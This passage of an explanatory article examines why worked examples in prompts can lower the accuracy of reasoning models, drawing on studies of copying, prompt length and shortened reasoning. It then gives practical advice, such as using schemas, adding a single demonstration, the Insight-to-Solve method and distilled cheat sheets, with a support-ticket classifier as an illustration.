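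The copied step is true. The eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even. If it is also a multiple of 11, it must be 0 or at least 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four of these digits can't add up to more than 26. The difference is therefore 0, and both sums are 18.

The model had a correct number without the argument for it, and it had not accounted for the last digit. Equal sums allow 4,608 arrangements, but only half of them, 2,304, end in an even digit. A model that stopped at the copied step would answer 4,608, twice the correct count. The harm in this case comes less from a false step than from the analysis the model skipped once it had something to copy.

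#### The sixteen chairs

Another AIME question has eight people choosing seats in a row of sixteen chairs so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. Two people may sit together, but three in a row may not. The demonstration came from a problem that forbids adjacent pairs, and its solution lists those pairs (A and B, B and C, and so on). The useful lesson was to list the patterns the rule forbids, here chairs 1-2-3, 2-3-4 and so on up to 14-15-16. Instead of making a list, the model applied the demonstration's rule that no two people may sit next to each other.

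This reduces the number of possible sets of chairs from 2,907 to nine. The eight empty chairs create nine gaps, counting the two ends of the row, and the correct rule allows up to two people in each gap. Under the model's rule each gap can hold only one person, so the eight people fill all but one of the gaps, and there are nine choices for the gap left unfilled.

Wang and colleagues classify this as failed transfer, but one could also call it copying, since the model took its rule from the demonstration. A physics case fits the second label better. The demonstration uses three steps to calculate how far an unstable particle travels: it finds the particle's lifetime at rest, then the longer lifetime measured in the laboratory, then the distance. The test question needed the same steps, but the model skipped the second, so its distance was too short.

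#### Removing the demonstrations before the answer

To separate the two stages, Wang and colleagues used a method they call two-step inference. The model receives the question with one demonstration and writes its trace, and the researchers stop it before it answers. They then give it a new prompt containing only the question and the trace, and it writes the answer. This replaces p(y | x, z, D) with p(y | x, z) in the formula and leaves the other term unchanged.

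In tests of Qwen3-1.7B and the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, two-step inference was more accurate than an ordinary prompt with one demonstration, but less accurate than a prompt with none. Two-step inference hides the demonstration after the model writes its trace and before it writes its answer. If the demonstration had done harm only while the model was writing its answer, hiding it should have returned accuracy to the zero-shot level. If all the harm had occurred in the trace, hiding it afterwards should not have helped. The partial recovery suggests that demonstrations affect both stages.

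The evidence for harm at the answer stage is weaker than it looks. Removing an AIME demonstration also frees almost 7,000 tokens, and a second call gives the model another chance to finish a solution or format its answer correctly. A control that made two calls but kept the demonstration would show how much of the recovery comes from these advantages. The remaining loss is easier to interpret, because the traces were written with the demonstration in view and the model did worse with them than with its own zero-shot traces.

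A user can spot copying when the trace contains numbers, phrases or conditions that are in a demonstration but not in the question. Errors should be most common on questions that are worded like a demonstration but have a different structure. If random demonstrations of the same length did as much harm as similar ones, misleading resemblance could not be the main cause. Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison, and their cases give examples of the mistakes but don't show how often they occur.

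### Length and distraction

Correct examples can also lower accuracy by making the prompt long. The model then has to find the user's question among several others, each with a worked solution.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, found a severe case of this in Ministral 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The test consisted of 200 competition problems from MATH. The demonstrations were correct solutions that the researchers had collected by running models on separate training problems. They either drew these at random or retrieved similar ones from problems that the model solved on only some attempts. The solutions to these harder problems were much longer:

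| Demonstrations | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Wrong answers that match a demonstration's answer, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 87.5% | not given |
| 3 random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 retrieved | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
| 3 retrieved | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Replacing three random demonstrations with three long retrieved ones lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using only one retrieved demonstration returned the prompt to its earlier length and raised accuracy to 68.5%. One long demonstration therefore lowered accuracy about as much as three short ones, so length seems to matter more than the number of extra questions in the prompt. Even with the single demonstration, accuracy was still 19 points lower than with none.

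The last column suggests why longer demonstrations lowered accuracy. With three retrieved demonstrations, Ministral got 73.5% of the problems wrong, and in almost nine out of ten of these errors it gave the answer to a demonstration. Some matches may be coincidences, since many answers in MATH are small whole numbers, but coincidence cannot explain a rise from 15% to 64% of responses. Among the remaining responses, accuracy was 74%, compared with about 80% in the two shorter conditions. Long demonstrations therefore made the model somewhat worse at solving the problem and much more likely to give a demonstration's answer instead.

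Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from 67.7% without demonstrations to 77.9% with three random ones and 74.1% with three retrieved ones. Much of this gain may come from formatting, because Gemma often failed to put its answer in the required box. When a second model extracted the answers from responses marked wrong, Gemma's score without demonstrations rose to about 91%. Qwen3-8B lost 3.4 points with random demonstrations. The fall to 26.5% occurred in Ministral and may not be typical of reasoning models.

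In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to hold the quality of the examples constant. For each test problem, they wrote a version that needs the same solution process but has a different final answer, and used it as the demonstration. One such example improved accuracy considerably. They then lengthened the prompt by repeating that example or adding unrelated ones. Accuracy rose at first, but in a long enough prompt it fell below the level without demonstrations, even when the added text consisted only of copies of the ideal example. Zhang and colleagues conclude that length alone can lower accuracy. But repeating the example also repeats its final answer, which is wrong for the test problem, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of length from the effect of copying.

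These results make length a plausible alternative explanation for the accuracy losses that Wang and colleagues found with long traces. If length is the cause, shortening the demonstrations should help. Replacing them with irrelevant text of the same length is another test, since length alone cannot be the cause if that text does no harm. If many wrong answers match those in the demonstrations, this suggests that the model has lost track of which question to answer, and it may be worth testing a clear label before the user's question.

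### Weaker or shorter reasoning

Language models tend to imitate the style of the prompt, so a three-line worked example may lead a reasoning model to answer just as briefly and skip the checking that makes it accurate. Similarly, *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written solutions used as training demonstrations often leave out reflection and verification, so imitating them can keep a model from finding better ways to reason.

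This explanation combines two claims, that the examples are worse than the model's own reasoning and that they make its reasoning shorter. The first claim cannot explain all the losses, since even R1's careful traces lowered accuracy. The second is consistent with that result, because even a long and careful example could make a model stop earlier on its own problem.

*Reasoning Shift* provides the best evidence for such an effect, although it did not use demonstrations in the usual sense. Its researchers gave models a problem by itself, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, or as the second problem in a conversation. The conversation resembles a 1-shot prompt, since an unrelated problem and the model's own answer come before the new question. These are the results on GPQA Diamond for three of the five models:

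| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1%, 12,364 tokens | 82.1%, 6,939 tokens | 83.8%, 4,722 tokens |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3%, 10,762 tokens | 57.6%, 3,711 tokens | 72.5%, 4,476 tokens |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6%, 12,927 tokens | 89.6%, 10,922 tokens | 88.7%, 3,334 tokens |

An earlier problem shortened these models' reasoning by 58% to 74%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a few hundred tokens of extra text were enough to shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer insertions halved it.

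Reasoning traces became shorter mostly after the first candidate answer. In an analysis of Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the Shakespeare extract cut the tokens before that answer by 12% and the tokens after it by 36%. The model reached an answer at nearly the usual point, then checked it less. When it mentioned the extract, it dismissed the text as irrelevant, so it had not misunderstood the task.

A second test showed that extra text before the problem made the model more likely to stop. The researchers took nearly finished traces, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones, varying the amount of extra text. With none, 21% of the traces ended within those 64 tokens. With 16,000 tokens of it, 46% did, and the word "wait" appeared at most half as often. The earlier reasoning was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the difference.

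Shorter reasoning did not always lower accuracy. Gemini used 74% fewer tokens after another problem and lost less than a point of accuracy, while gpt-oss-120b lost almost 21 points after the Shakespeare extract. On a set of olympiad problems, the losses were mostly on the medium and hard ones, where rechecking presumably matters more. Ge and colleagues also saw far fewer reflections with examples, but accuracy often rose in their experiment.

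Forcing the models to check their work again did not fully solve the problem, because the added checks were less effective when the irrelevant text was still in the prompt. So the text must affect the quality of the reasoning as well as its length.

If a model uses far fewer reasoning tokens and makes errors that rechecking would have caught, this suggests that the examples shortened its reasoning. If accuracy falls while the traces stay as long as before, shortening cannot be the explanation. Replacing the examples with the model's own correct solutions to the same problems tests whether poor example quality is to blame. If accuracy still falls by the same amount, quality was not the cause.

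### Conflict between examples and instructions

Examples can conflict with a prompt's instructions, so OpenAI advises users to match the two closely. When they do conflict, the model may follow the examples, follow the instructions, or try to satisfy both.

Some indirect evidence comes from IFBench, a test of how well models follow unusual instructions about their output. Each question has its own requirements, so a successful response to one question may break the rules of the next. Zhang and colleagues found that three random demonstrations lowered the scores of all three models:

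| Model | No demonstrations | 3 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32.4% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.8% | 34.6% |
| Ministral 3 8B Instruct | 28.5% | 26.5% |

The models may have lost accuracy because they sometimes imitated the demonstrations instead of following the new instructions, or because the longer prompts distracted them. The scores are consistent with both explanations. Reading the failed responses could help tell them apart, because imitation would leave traces of the demonstrations' requirements in those responses.

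Examples can also conflict with what a model learned in training. *The Few-shot Dilemma*, by Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), tested models on sorting software requirements into classes such as security and performance. The original labels followed an older version of an international standard. GPT-4o scored 76% on these labels and 90.5% after the researchers relabelled the data to match the current version, and all the models reached their best scores with fewer examples. Tang and colleagues suggest the new labels agreed better with what the models already knew. But the researchers also cut the number of classes from twelve to nine, which would have made the task easier.

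When examples lower accuracy because they conflict with the instructions, the wrong answers tend to have the same unit, length, layout or label as the examples. Correcting the examples to match the instructions should remove the loss. If it doesn't, the loss has another cause. A conflict is unlikely to explain the losses Wang and colleagues reported on AIME, where every answer is a single whole number.

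### Mismatch with training

A reasoning model might do worse with examples because its training prompts contained none. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a short template describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant first reasons and then answers, with tags around the reasoning and the answer. The template ends with one question and the cue for the assistant to begin. Each training step used 32 questions, so over 10,400 steps R1-Zero trained on about 330,000 prompts, including repeats, none of which contained an example.

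Training may have tied long, careful reasoning to prompts without solved examples. When a prompt opens with several solved problems, the model might partly fall back on the way it continued such text before it learned to reason. This is a conjecture. DeepSeek does not give a reason for R1's sensitivity to examples, and no published experiment appears to test this explanation directly.

There are reasons to doubt that a mismatch in prompt layout explains the drop in accuracy. DeepSeek's warning is about R1, not R1-Zero, and R1's training also included general instructions and a wider range of prompts. R1 became more accurate with examples when Huang and Wang had it sort product reviews. A layout mismatch might make examples less useful, but evidently they can still help.

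Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against a mismatch in style as the cause. Wang and colleagues cite a theory that reading demonstrations affects a model much as a little further training on them would. If so, R1's traces should have done little harm to models distilled from R1, which had already trained on such traces, but accuracy still fell. The layout of the prompts could still have been unfamiliar, because a model can train on thousands of individual traces without ever seeing one placed before another question.

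A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model by reinforcement learning, one on bare questions and the other on questions with demonstrations. If mismatch is the cause, adding demonstrations to the test prompts should lower the second copy's accuracy less than the first's, or not at all. If both copies lose the same amount, the conjecture is wrong.

Some developers already train models in the second way. *Tulu 3* put demonstrations before some of its training problems. *LightSearcher* (2025), which trains a model to search for information, adds one successful earlier search to each prompt during reinforcement learning. *SuperRL* (2025) lists the use of existing solutions as few-shot examples among its failed attempts and design changes, but that entry is about how to train a model and doesn't show how well the trained model handles examples. None of the three projects compared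 matching copies as the test requires.

Mismatch is hard for users to recognise because it produces no copied text or characteristic error. It is a more plausible explanation if even short, relevant examples lower accuracy across many kinds of task, but the same information written as an instruction does not.

### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

Examples can also lower accuracy in models that do not reason at length, which researchers noticed before reasoning models existed. *Resprompt* (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA-65B and LLaMA2-70B on math problems with its own style of worked examples, and found that adding more of them sometimes lowered accuracy. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that prompts with worked examples did worse than zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts in several settings, and suggests that the examples introduced biases.

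Tang and colleagues provide the most systematic results. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with up to 160 examples, mostly on deciding whether a software requirement is functional (what the system should do) or non-functional (how well it should do it). They measured F1, a score that combines how many of the items a model puts in a class belong there with how many of the class's items it finds. On the larger of two datasets, the scores followed several patterns:

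| Model | F1 as the number of examples grew |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | Peaked at about 5 to 20 examples, then gradually fell |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rose, then levelled off |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Fell from the beginning |
| Mistral 7B | Kept rising |

Tang and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how well each model handles long prompts. With more than 20 examples, Llama 3.2 3B labelled every requirement as functional or seemed to guess. Its small size may be part of the reason, but Mistral 7B is also small and kept improving. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* describes four different patterns across five other models, so there may be no general rule.

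These results show that examples can lower performance even in models that were not trained in long reasoning, but they do not show that such training has no effect. In most of Tang and colleagues' models, the first few examples helped and the decline came later, whereas Wang and colleagues' reasoning models lost accuracy with the first example. The studies also used very different tasks and examples. Tang and colleagues' models sorted requirements, which involves labels that a model may need to see, and their examples were single sentences instead of traces of thousands of tokens. Ministral is a closer match, because it lost 19 points on mathematics with three worked examples.

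#### Evidence from different stages of training

*Reasoning Shift* comes close to the comparison that would settle the question. Its researchers tested several versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MATH-500. Three of them are successive stages of the Think model. The first comes after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the next after training on pairs of better and worse responses, and the final one after reinforcement learning. The Instruct version does not write long traces:

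| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Problem alone | After another problem | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 91.2% | 90.5% | −0.7 points | +18% |
| Think, fine-tuned on traces | 94.5% | 89.1% | −5.4 points | −40% |
| Think, after preference training | 93.5% | 88.7% | −4.8 points | −22% |
| Think, final | 95.2% | 92.2% | −3.0 points | −24% |

The loss was already present after fine-tuning on traces, before any reinforcement learning. It was 5.4 points at that stage and 3.0 points in the final model. That difference is only 12 problems out of 500, so it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning made the model more robust. But the results don't support the idea that reinforcement learning created the weakness. Learning to write long traces is a more plausible cause, whichever method a developer uses to teach it.

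The same study found that Qwen3.5-27B shortened its output after irrelevant text by 53% in thinking mode but by only 19% with thinking switched off. Both modes use the same weights, so the difference must come from how the model was responding. Long traces may simply contain more optional checking that the model can skip. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of tasks such as recognising palindromes, also ran models in both modes, with zero, one and four examples. With one example, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off, while Gemma 4 31B did about equally well in both modes. Such comparisons show what long reasoning does in a given prompt, but they cannot separate the effects of different training methods.

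Fine-tuning on chains of thought may also weaken a model's ability to use information from earlier in the prompt. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) found that it made models worse at retrieving facts from long texts, whereas fine-tuning the same models on ordinary instructions largely preserved this ability and often improved it. The paper's explanation is that each step in a chain of thought depends mostly on the steps just before it, so training strengthens short-range connections at the expense of long-range ones. The models were hybrids, which combine attention with other ways of processing text, so the finding may not apply to standard models like those in Wang and colleagues' tests. Poor recall would explain why a model fails to use a method from a demonstration, but it is a weaker explanation for why a model copies one.

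#### The missing comparison

The Olmo results come from prompts with an unrelated earlier problem. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison with demonstrations chosen to help. It would take one model before and after reinforcement learning and test both versions on the same questions, with and without the same examples. The quantity of interest is

(few-shot − zero-shot after training) − (few-shot − zero-shot before training)

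Suppose examples raise accuracy from 40% to 50% before training and lower it from 80% to 75% afterwards. The effect of examples has changed by −15 points, from +10 to −5. A less accurate model has more room to improve, so the questions should be hard enough that neither version scores near 100%. The study would also need a distilled version of the model, to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of long reasoning in general.

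Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared models before and after instruction tuning, with and without examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the base models did better with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts, by almost 33 points for Llama 3 70B. The instruction-tuned versions matched or overtook them only when the prompt included examples. Here, further training made examples more important, the opposite of what people often say about reasoning models. Both versions need testing with and without examples, because results from either prompt alone would have been misleading about the effect of training.

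The models for such a study already exist. Olmo has separate checkpoints for fine-tuning on traces and for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek has released both R1-Zero and the base model it was trained from. Testing each model with short solutions, long traces and filler of equal length would show whether reinforcement learning changes the effect of examples, and whether that change depends on the examples' content or only on their length.

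## How to use examples with a reasoning model

Since examples help on some tasks and hurt on others, the safest way to write a prompt is to start without them and add one only when a test shows that the model needs it. The decisions come in this order:

1. State the goal, the constraints and the output format in words.
2. If only the format matters, enforce it with a schema.
3. If a test still finds a fault, add one demonstration that addresses it.
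4. Make the demonstration agree with the instructions.
5. If the task needs several demonstrations, vary them so that they share no accidental pattern.
6. Leave out long reasoning traces.
7. Repeat the test after each change of model.

### Describe the task first

A description can state a rule directly, but a model shown an example has to infer the rule and may get it wrong. Anthropic suggests checking for gaps in a description by showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task. Anything that confuses the colleague will probably confuse the model too.

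*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) calculates how many demonstrations a description can replace. In its mathematical model, each demonstration consists of d input numbers and one output, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise with variance 1. The task is to learn the d weights. A description gives approximate values for the weights, and its precision, c, is 1 divided by the variance of the true weights around those values.

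If almost nothing else is known about the weights, the prediction error is d/c with the description alone and d/(t − d − 1) with t demonstrations alone. The two are equal when

t = c + d + 1

With five weights and a description that is typically off by 0.1, c is 100, so the description is worth about 106 demonstrations.

The description is worth far less if it might be about the wrong task. With a 10% chance of that, the same description is worth fewer than five demonstrations, and making it more precise barely helps, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. Demonstrations provide that evidence, so once the prompt contains 100 of them, the same description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend pairing an instruction that may be wrong with demonstrations, though a rule the user is sure of can stand alone.

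These numbers don't carry over to ordinary prompts, where nobody can measure the precision of a sentence. But the researchers also tested language models on a simpler version of the task, predicting the next number from a source after seeing a few earlier ones. The most precise description of the source helped an ideal predictor as much as 34.6 demonstrations would. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B gained about as much from the description as the ideal predictor did. With reasoning off, none of the five models tested gained even a third as much. Written descriptions may therefore suit reasoning models especially well, at least when applying them takes some calculation.

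### Use a schema for the format

A schema is a machine-readable definition of the output, such as a list of the fields it must contain and the values each field may take. Many APIs can force a model's answer to follow a schema. For classification, Anthropic recommends a field that accepts only the valid labels. With a schema in place, the prompt no longer needs examples that only show the layout, and removing them also removes any risk that the model copies their content.

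A schema guarantees a valid label, but the label may still be incorrect. If the API can't enforce a schema, a program can check each answer and resend the prompt if the format is wrong.

### Add one demonstration for a fault that remains

Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) recommends starting with one example and adding more only if the output is still unsatisfactory. A single example also makes the test easier to interpret, because any change in the score must come from that example.

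Examples can show a model where to draw a line when that is hard to put into words. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), language models estimated patients' risk of dementia from their medical histories. Without examples, Qwen3-8B never gave a risk above 0.35, so at a threshold of 0.5 it identified nobody. With worked examples, its scores went up to 0.85, and it correctly identified three patients.

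The examples also improved how the model ranked patients. The chance that it scored a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it rose from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 65%. Higher scores alone can't explain this, since raising every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. The model also cited different evidence, mentioning neurological symptoms or delirium in 80% of cases with examples and 13% without. A written list of the relevant symptoms might have achieved some of this, but the experiment did not include one.

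The example should come from the same task and show the fault in question. Choosing the example whose wording is closest to the user's question is less dependable. Chung and colleagues found that selecting examples by similarity did not reliably help on reasoning tasks. Worked examples from related tasks can reduce performance, as they did for GPT-5.2 in economics.

#### Agreement with the instructions

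Examples that contradict the instructions can override them. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this with conversations in which the user asks for one behaviour, such as answering in a particular language, but the model's earlier replies, written by the researchers, show another. After repeated contradictions, models can switch from following the instruction to following the pattern, according to the summary of these results in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026). Standard capability benchmarks were a poor predictor of which models would switch, so a user can't count on a stronger model to ignore a bad example.

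When an example contradicts the instructions, it is often by accident. For instance, someone changes the instructions to ask for two decimal places and forgets that the example still shows a whole number. It helps to reread the examples whenever the instructions change.

#### Variety

Examples can share a feature that the user didn't mean to teach. If every complaint in the prompt is long and every compliment is short, a model may use length to tell them apart. To prevent this, the prompt should include pairs that look alike but have different answers, and pairs that look different but have the same answer. The order of the examples also matters, and Chung and colleagues found that it mattered more as the number of examples grew. Anyone who uses many examples should test more than one order.

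#### Long traces and new models

Full reasoning traces lowered accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests, so an example that has to show a method should do so in a line or two, as in the format Anthropic recommends.

An example that corrects a fault in one model may be useless or harmful in the next, as Microsoft found when it moved from GPT-4 to o1-preview. If you keep the test questions and a version of the prompt without examples, you can easily check whether each new model still has the fault, and remove the example if it doesn't.

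### A support-ticket classifier, before and after

The following case is an illustration, not an experiment. A company sorts support tickets with a prompt that contains five demonstrations:

> Sort the support ticket into a category.
>
> Ticket: I was charged twice in March.
>
> Category: billing
>
> Ticket: I cancelled last week, so please send my money back.
>
> Category: account
>
> Ticket: The app closes whenever I open a photo.
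>
> Category: technical
>
> Ticket: Could you add a dark mode?
>
> Category: other
>
> Ticket: I can't log in. The page says my plan stopped because my card expired.
>
> Category: billing
>
> Ticket: [new ticket]
>
> Category:

The rewritten prompt states the rules and keeps one example:

> Decide which team should handle the support ticket. Choose one category.
>
> billing: charges, invoices and payment cards
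>
> account: logins, cancellations and refunds
>
> technical: faults in the app or website
>
> other: anything else, including requests for new features
>
> A request for a refund always goes to account, even if the charge was a mistake.
>
> Otherwise, if one problem in the ticket causes another, choose the category of the cause.
>
> Example ticket: I can't log in. The page says my plan stopped because my card expired.
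>
> Example answer: {"category": "billing"}
>
> Ticket to sort: [new ticket]

The company sends this schema with each request, so that the answer can only be one of the four labels:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["billing", "account", "technical", "other"]
    }
  },
  "required": ["category"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
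```

The four removed examples had each supplied something that the new prompt has to replace:

| Removed example | What it supplied | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Charged twice | The label "billing" and its ordinary meaning | The definition of billing |
| Money back | The company's convention that refunds belong to account | The refund rule |
| App closes | The label "technical" and its ordinary meaning | The definition of technical |
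| Dark mode | The fact that feature requests have no category of their own | The definition of other |

All of them had also shown that the answer is a single lower-case label, which is now the schema's job.

Writing the rules exposed some gaps in the old prompt. A customer who writes "I was charged twice, please refund me" matches two of the old examples, which have different labels. The old prompt also didn't show how to label an ordinary login problem. Its only ticket about logging in was labelled "billing", which could have sent tickets about forgotten passwords to the wrong team. Its only question was labelled "other", so a model might have treated "How do I change my card?" as "other" too.

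The remaining example is needed only if the rule about causes doesn't work by itself. Suppose the company first runs the new prompt without any example on 200 past tickets. Twelve of them describe a login problem caused by a failed payment, and the model files nine of these under "account" instead of "billing". The company then adds the example and runs the same tickets again. It should also check the ordinary login problems, in case the example has led the model to file some of them under "billing".

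If that happens, a good second example would be "I forgot my password, so I can't update my card", with the answer "account". It mentions the same two things as the first example but has a different cause and label, so the model can't get both right by looking for the word "card".

### Insight-to-Solve

A worked solution to a hard mathematics problem is harder to replace with a few rules, because the useful part may differ from one question to the next. Wang and colleagues developed a method called Insight-to-Solve for such cases. The model reads the worked solution and takes notes on its approach, then solves the new problem using the notes but not the worked solution.

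Let x be the new question, x′ the demonstration's question and z′ its reasoning trace. The method has four steps:

1. Compare the problems. The model sees x and x′ and writes a comparison, c, of their structure, concepts and likely methods. The prompt forbids it to solve the new problem yet.
2. Extract the method. Using c and z′, the model writes an analysis, a, which lists techniques that should carry over and leaves out the rest.
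3. Withhold the demonstration's solution. The trace z′ is absent from every later prompt, so the model can't copy its steps.
4. Solve. The model writes its own trace from x and a, then gives the answer.

In the published prompts, the model can see the demonstration's question and the comparison while it solves the new problem. But the solution is hidden before the trace begins, whereas two-step inference hides it afterwards.

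Each of the first two steps targets one of the mistakes that Wang and colleagues identified. In the problem about the sixteen chairs, a good comparison would note that both problems restrict who may sit together, but one forbids pairs and the other groups of three. A good analysis would keep the technique of listing the forbidden patterns but drop the list itself. In one of the paper's own cases, a model had calculated a quantum-mechanical probability by squaring a product of two vectors without first normalising them (scaling them to length 1). The analysis listed normalisation as a step, and the model then reached the correct answer, 1/3.

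#### The refinement loop

An extended version, Insight-to-Solve+, revises the trace before the model gives its answer. Each round has three parts:

1. Suggest. The model looks for one problem in the trace, which can be an error in calculation, a gap in the logic, an unverified assumption or a misreading of the question. It also proposes a check, such as recalculating a value or trying an extreme case. It does this several times to produce a set of candidates.
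2. Review. The model evaluates the candidates and picks the one most likely to correct the trace.
3. Refine. The model rewrites the trace to fix the problem and pass the check.

The loop ends after a set number of rounds or when the trace stops improving. Wang and colleagues tried up to three rounds.

#### Results

The researchers compared both versions with direct answering, which means an ordinary zero-shot prompt, and with majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers. The scores are averages over five runs:

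| Model and test | Direct | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2025 | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 44.7% | 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GPQA Diamond | 51.3% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 55.2% |
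| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GPQA Diamond | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.6% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPQA Diamond | 39.0% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 41.9% | 42.4% |

Both versions scored higher than direct answering in every row, whereas the same kind of demonstration had lowered accuracy when the researchers simply put it in the prompt. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the paper's introduction says the extended version gained 12.0 points on AIME and 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but the scores in the tables give gains of 9.3 and 3.9. The table figures are more likely to be right, because they are the same in three tables.

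The extended version's scores are also slightly inflated. For each model and test, the main results use whichever of the three rounds scored highest, and a user couldn't know in advance which round that would be. With three rounds every time, the 7-billion-parameter model would score 54.1% on GPQA Diamond instead of 55.2%, and Qwen3-1.7B would score 42.0% on AIME instead of 42.7%.

#### Whether the gain is worth the extra calls

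Voting needs no demonstrations and achieved most of the same improvement. Insight-to-Solve beat a vote of three by 1.3 to 2.7 points on AIME, which is less than one problem out of 30, and by 0.1 or 0.2 points on GPQA Diamond. The extended version, which makes roughly as many calls as a vote of 32, lost to that vote with all three models on AIME and with one of the three on GPQA Diamond. Its only clear win was by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond, with the 14-billion-parameter model.

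Wang and colleagues gave each method the same number of calls that include the new question, but such calls can take very different amounts of computation. A vote of three produces three full traces. Insight-to-Solve produces one, plus a comparison and an analysis that are usually shorter, but the model must also process a long demonstration. Insight-to-Solve's calls have to run one after another, while votes can run at the same time. It also requires a collection of solved problems and a way to search it.

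The demonstrations may not have caused the improvement. Self-Refine, an older method, has a model criticise and revise its own answer without any demonstration. It beat the basic version of Insight-to-Solve for all three models on GPQA Diamond, and for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME (56.7% against 54.0%). Some of the benefit could therefore come from taking several passes at the problem. A useful control would be to run the same steps with a randomly chosen demonstration. If accuracy rose by as much, the method in the demonstration could not be the reason.

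For a problem with a single short answer, voting is therefore the better first choice. Insight-to-Solve makes more sense when the answers, such as explanations or designs, can't be counted as votes and a good collection of solved cases already exists. Its results on open-ended questions were mixed. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 57.7% to 66.6% on a general set, and to 68.4% with refinement, but the 7-billion-parameter model scored 49.3% with refinement, two points below direct answering. GPT-4.1 both wrote the reference answers and judged the responses, so these scores partly measure agreement with GPT-4.1.

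If the extra calls are acceptable, one round of refinement is a reasonable limit. The first round raised the 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 54.0% to 59.3%, and two more rounds added only 0.7 points.

### Distilling demonstrations into written guidance

Insight-to-Solve extracts a method from the demonstrations each time it answers a question. When the questions all belong to the same task, a model can instead read all the demonstrations once and write down what they have in common. Later prompts contain only these notes, so the model doesn't have to reread the demonstrations.

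Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, gave GPT-4.1 100 or 150 worked examples of a task. They asked it to find the ones it considered hardest and write a cheat sheet covering only the difficult points. In later prompts they used the sheet with two examples to show the format. These are averages over eight reasoning tasks:

| Contents of the prompt | Accuracy | Input tokens |
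|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 8 retrieved examples (best of three methods) | 89.1% | 2,294 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The sheet kept most of the benefit of the full set with about a twentieth of the tokens. People can also read and correct it. On one task, the model had to decide whom a pronoun referred to, or answer "ambiguous" if the sentence didn't make this clear. The sheet included advice to use common sense, and the model often picked a person when it should have answered "ambiguous". Honda and colleagues replaced that advice with a rule against it, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. Finding the same fault in a list of 150 examples would have been much harder.

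The experiment is weak evidence on whether a reasoning model's prompt should include examples or a cheat sheet, because GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and there was no zero-shot comparison. Honda and colleagues also chose the eight tasks because GPT-4.1 did better on them with many examples than with eight. On MATH-500, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, the cheat sheet did no better than eight examples.

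#### Guidance in place of reasoning

Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, used written guidance to replace some of the reasoning itself. They collected records of a model's attempts at 35 to 50 tasks in each of four areas. A coding agent then looked for common mistakes and wrote 40 to 130 lines of advice, which the researchers call a skill. They added it to the prompt of the same model with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4-mini's success rates on new tasks were:

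| Area | Reasoning off | Reasoning off, with skill | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text game | 56.7% | 78.7% | 71.3% |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 56.0% | 61.3% |
| Telecom support | 19.2% | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Retail support | 32.5% | 40.8% | 35.0% |

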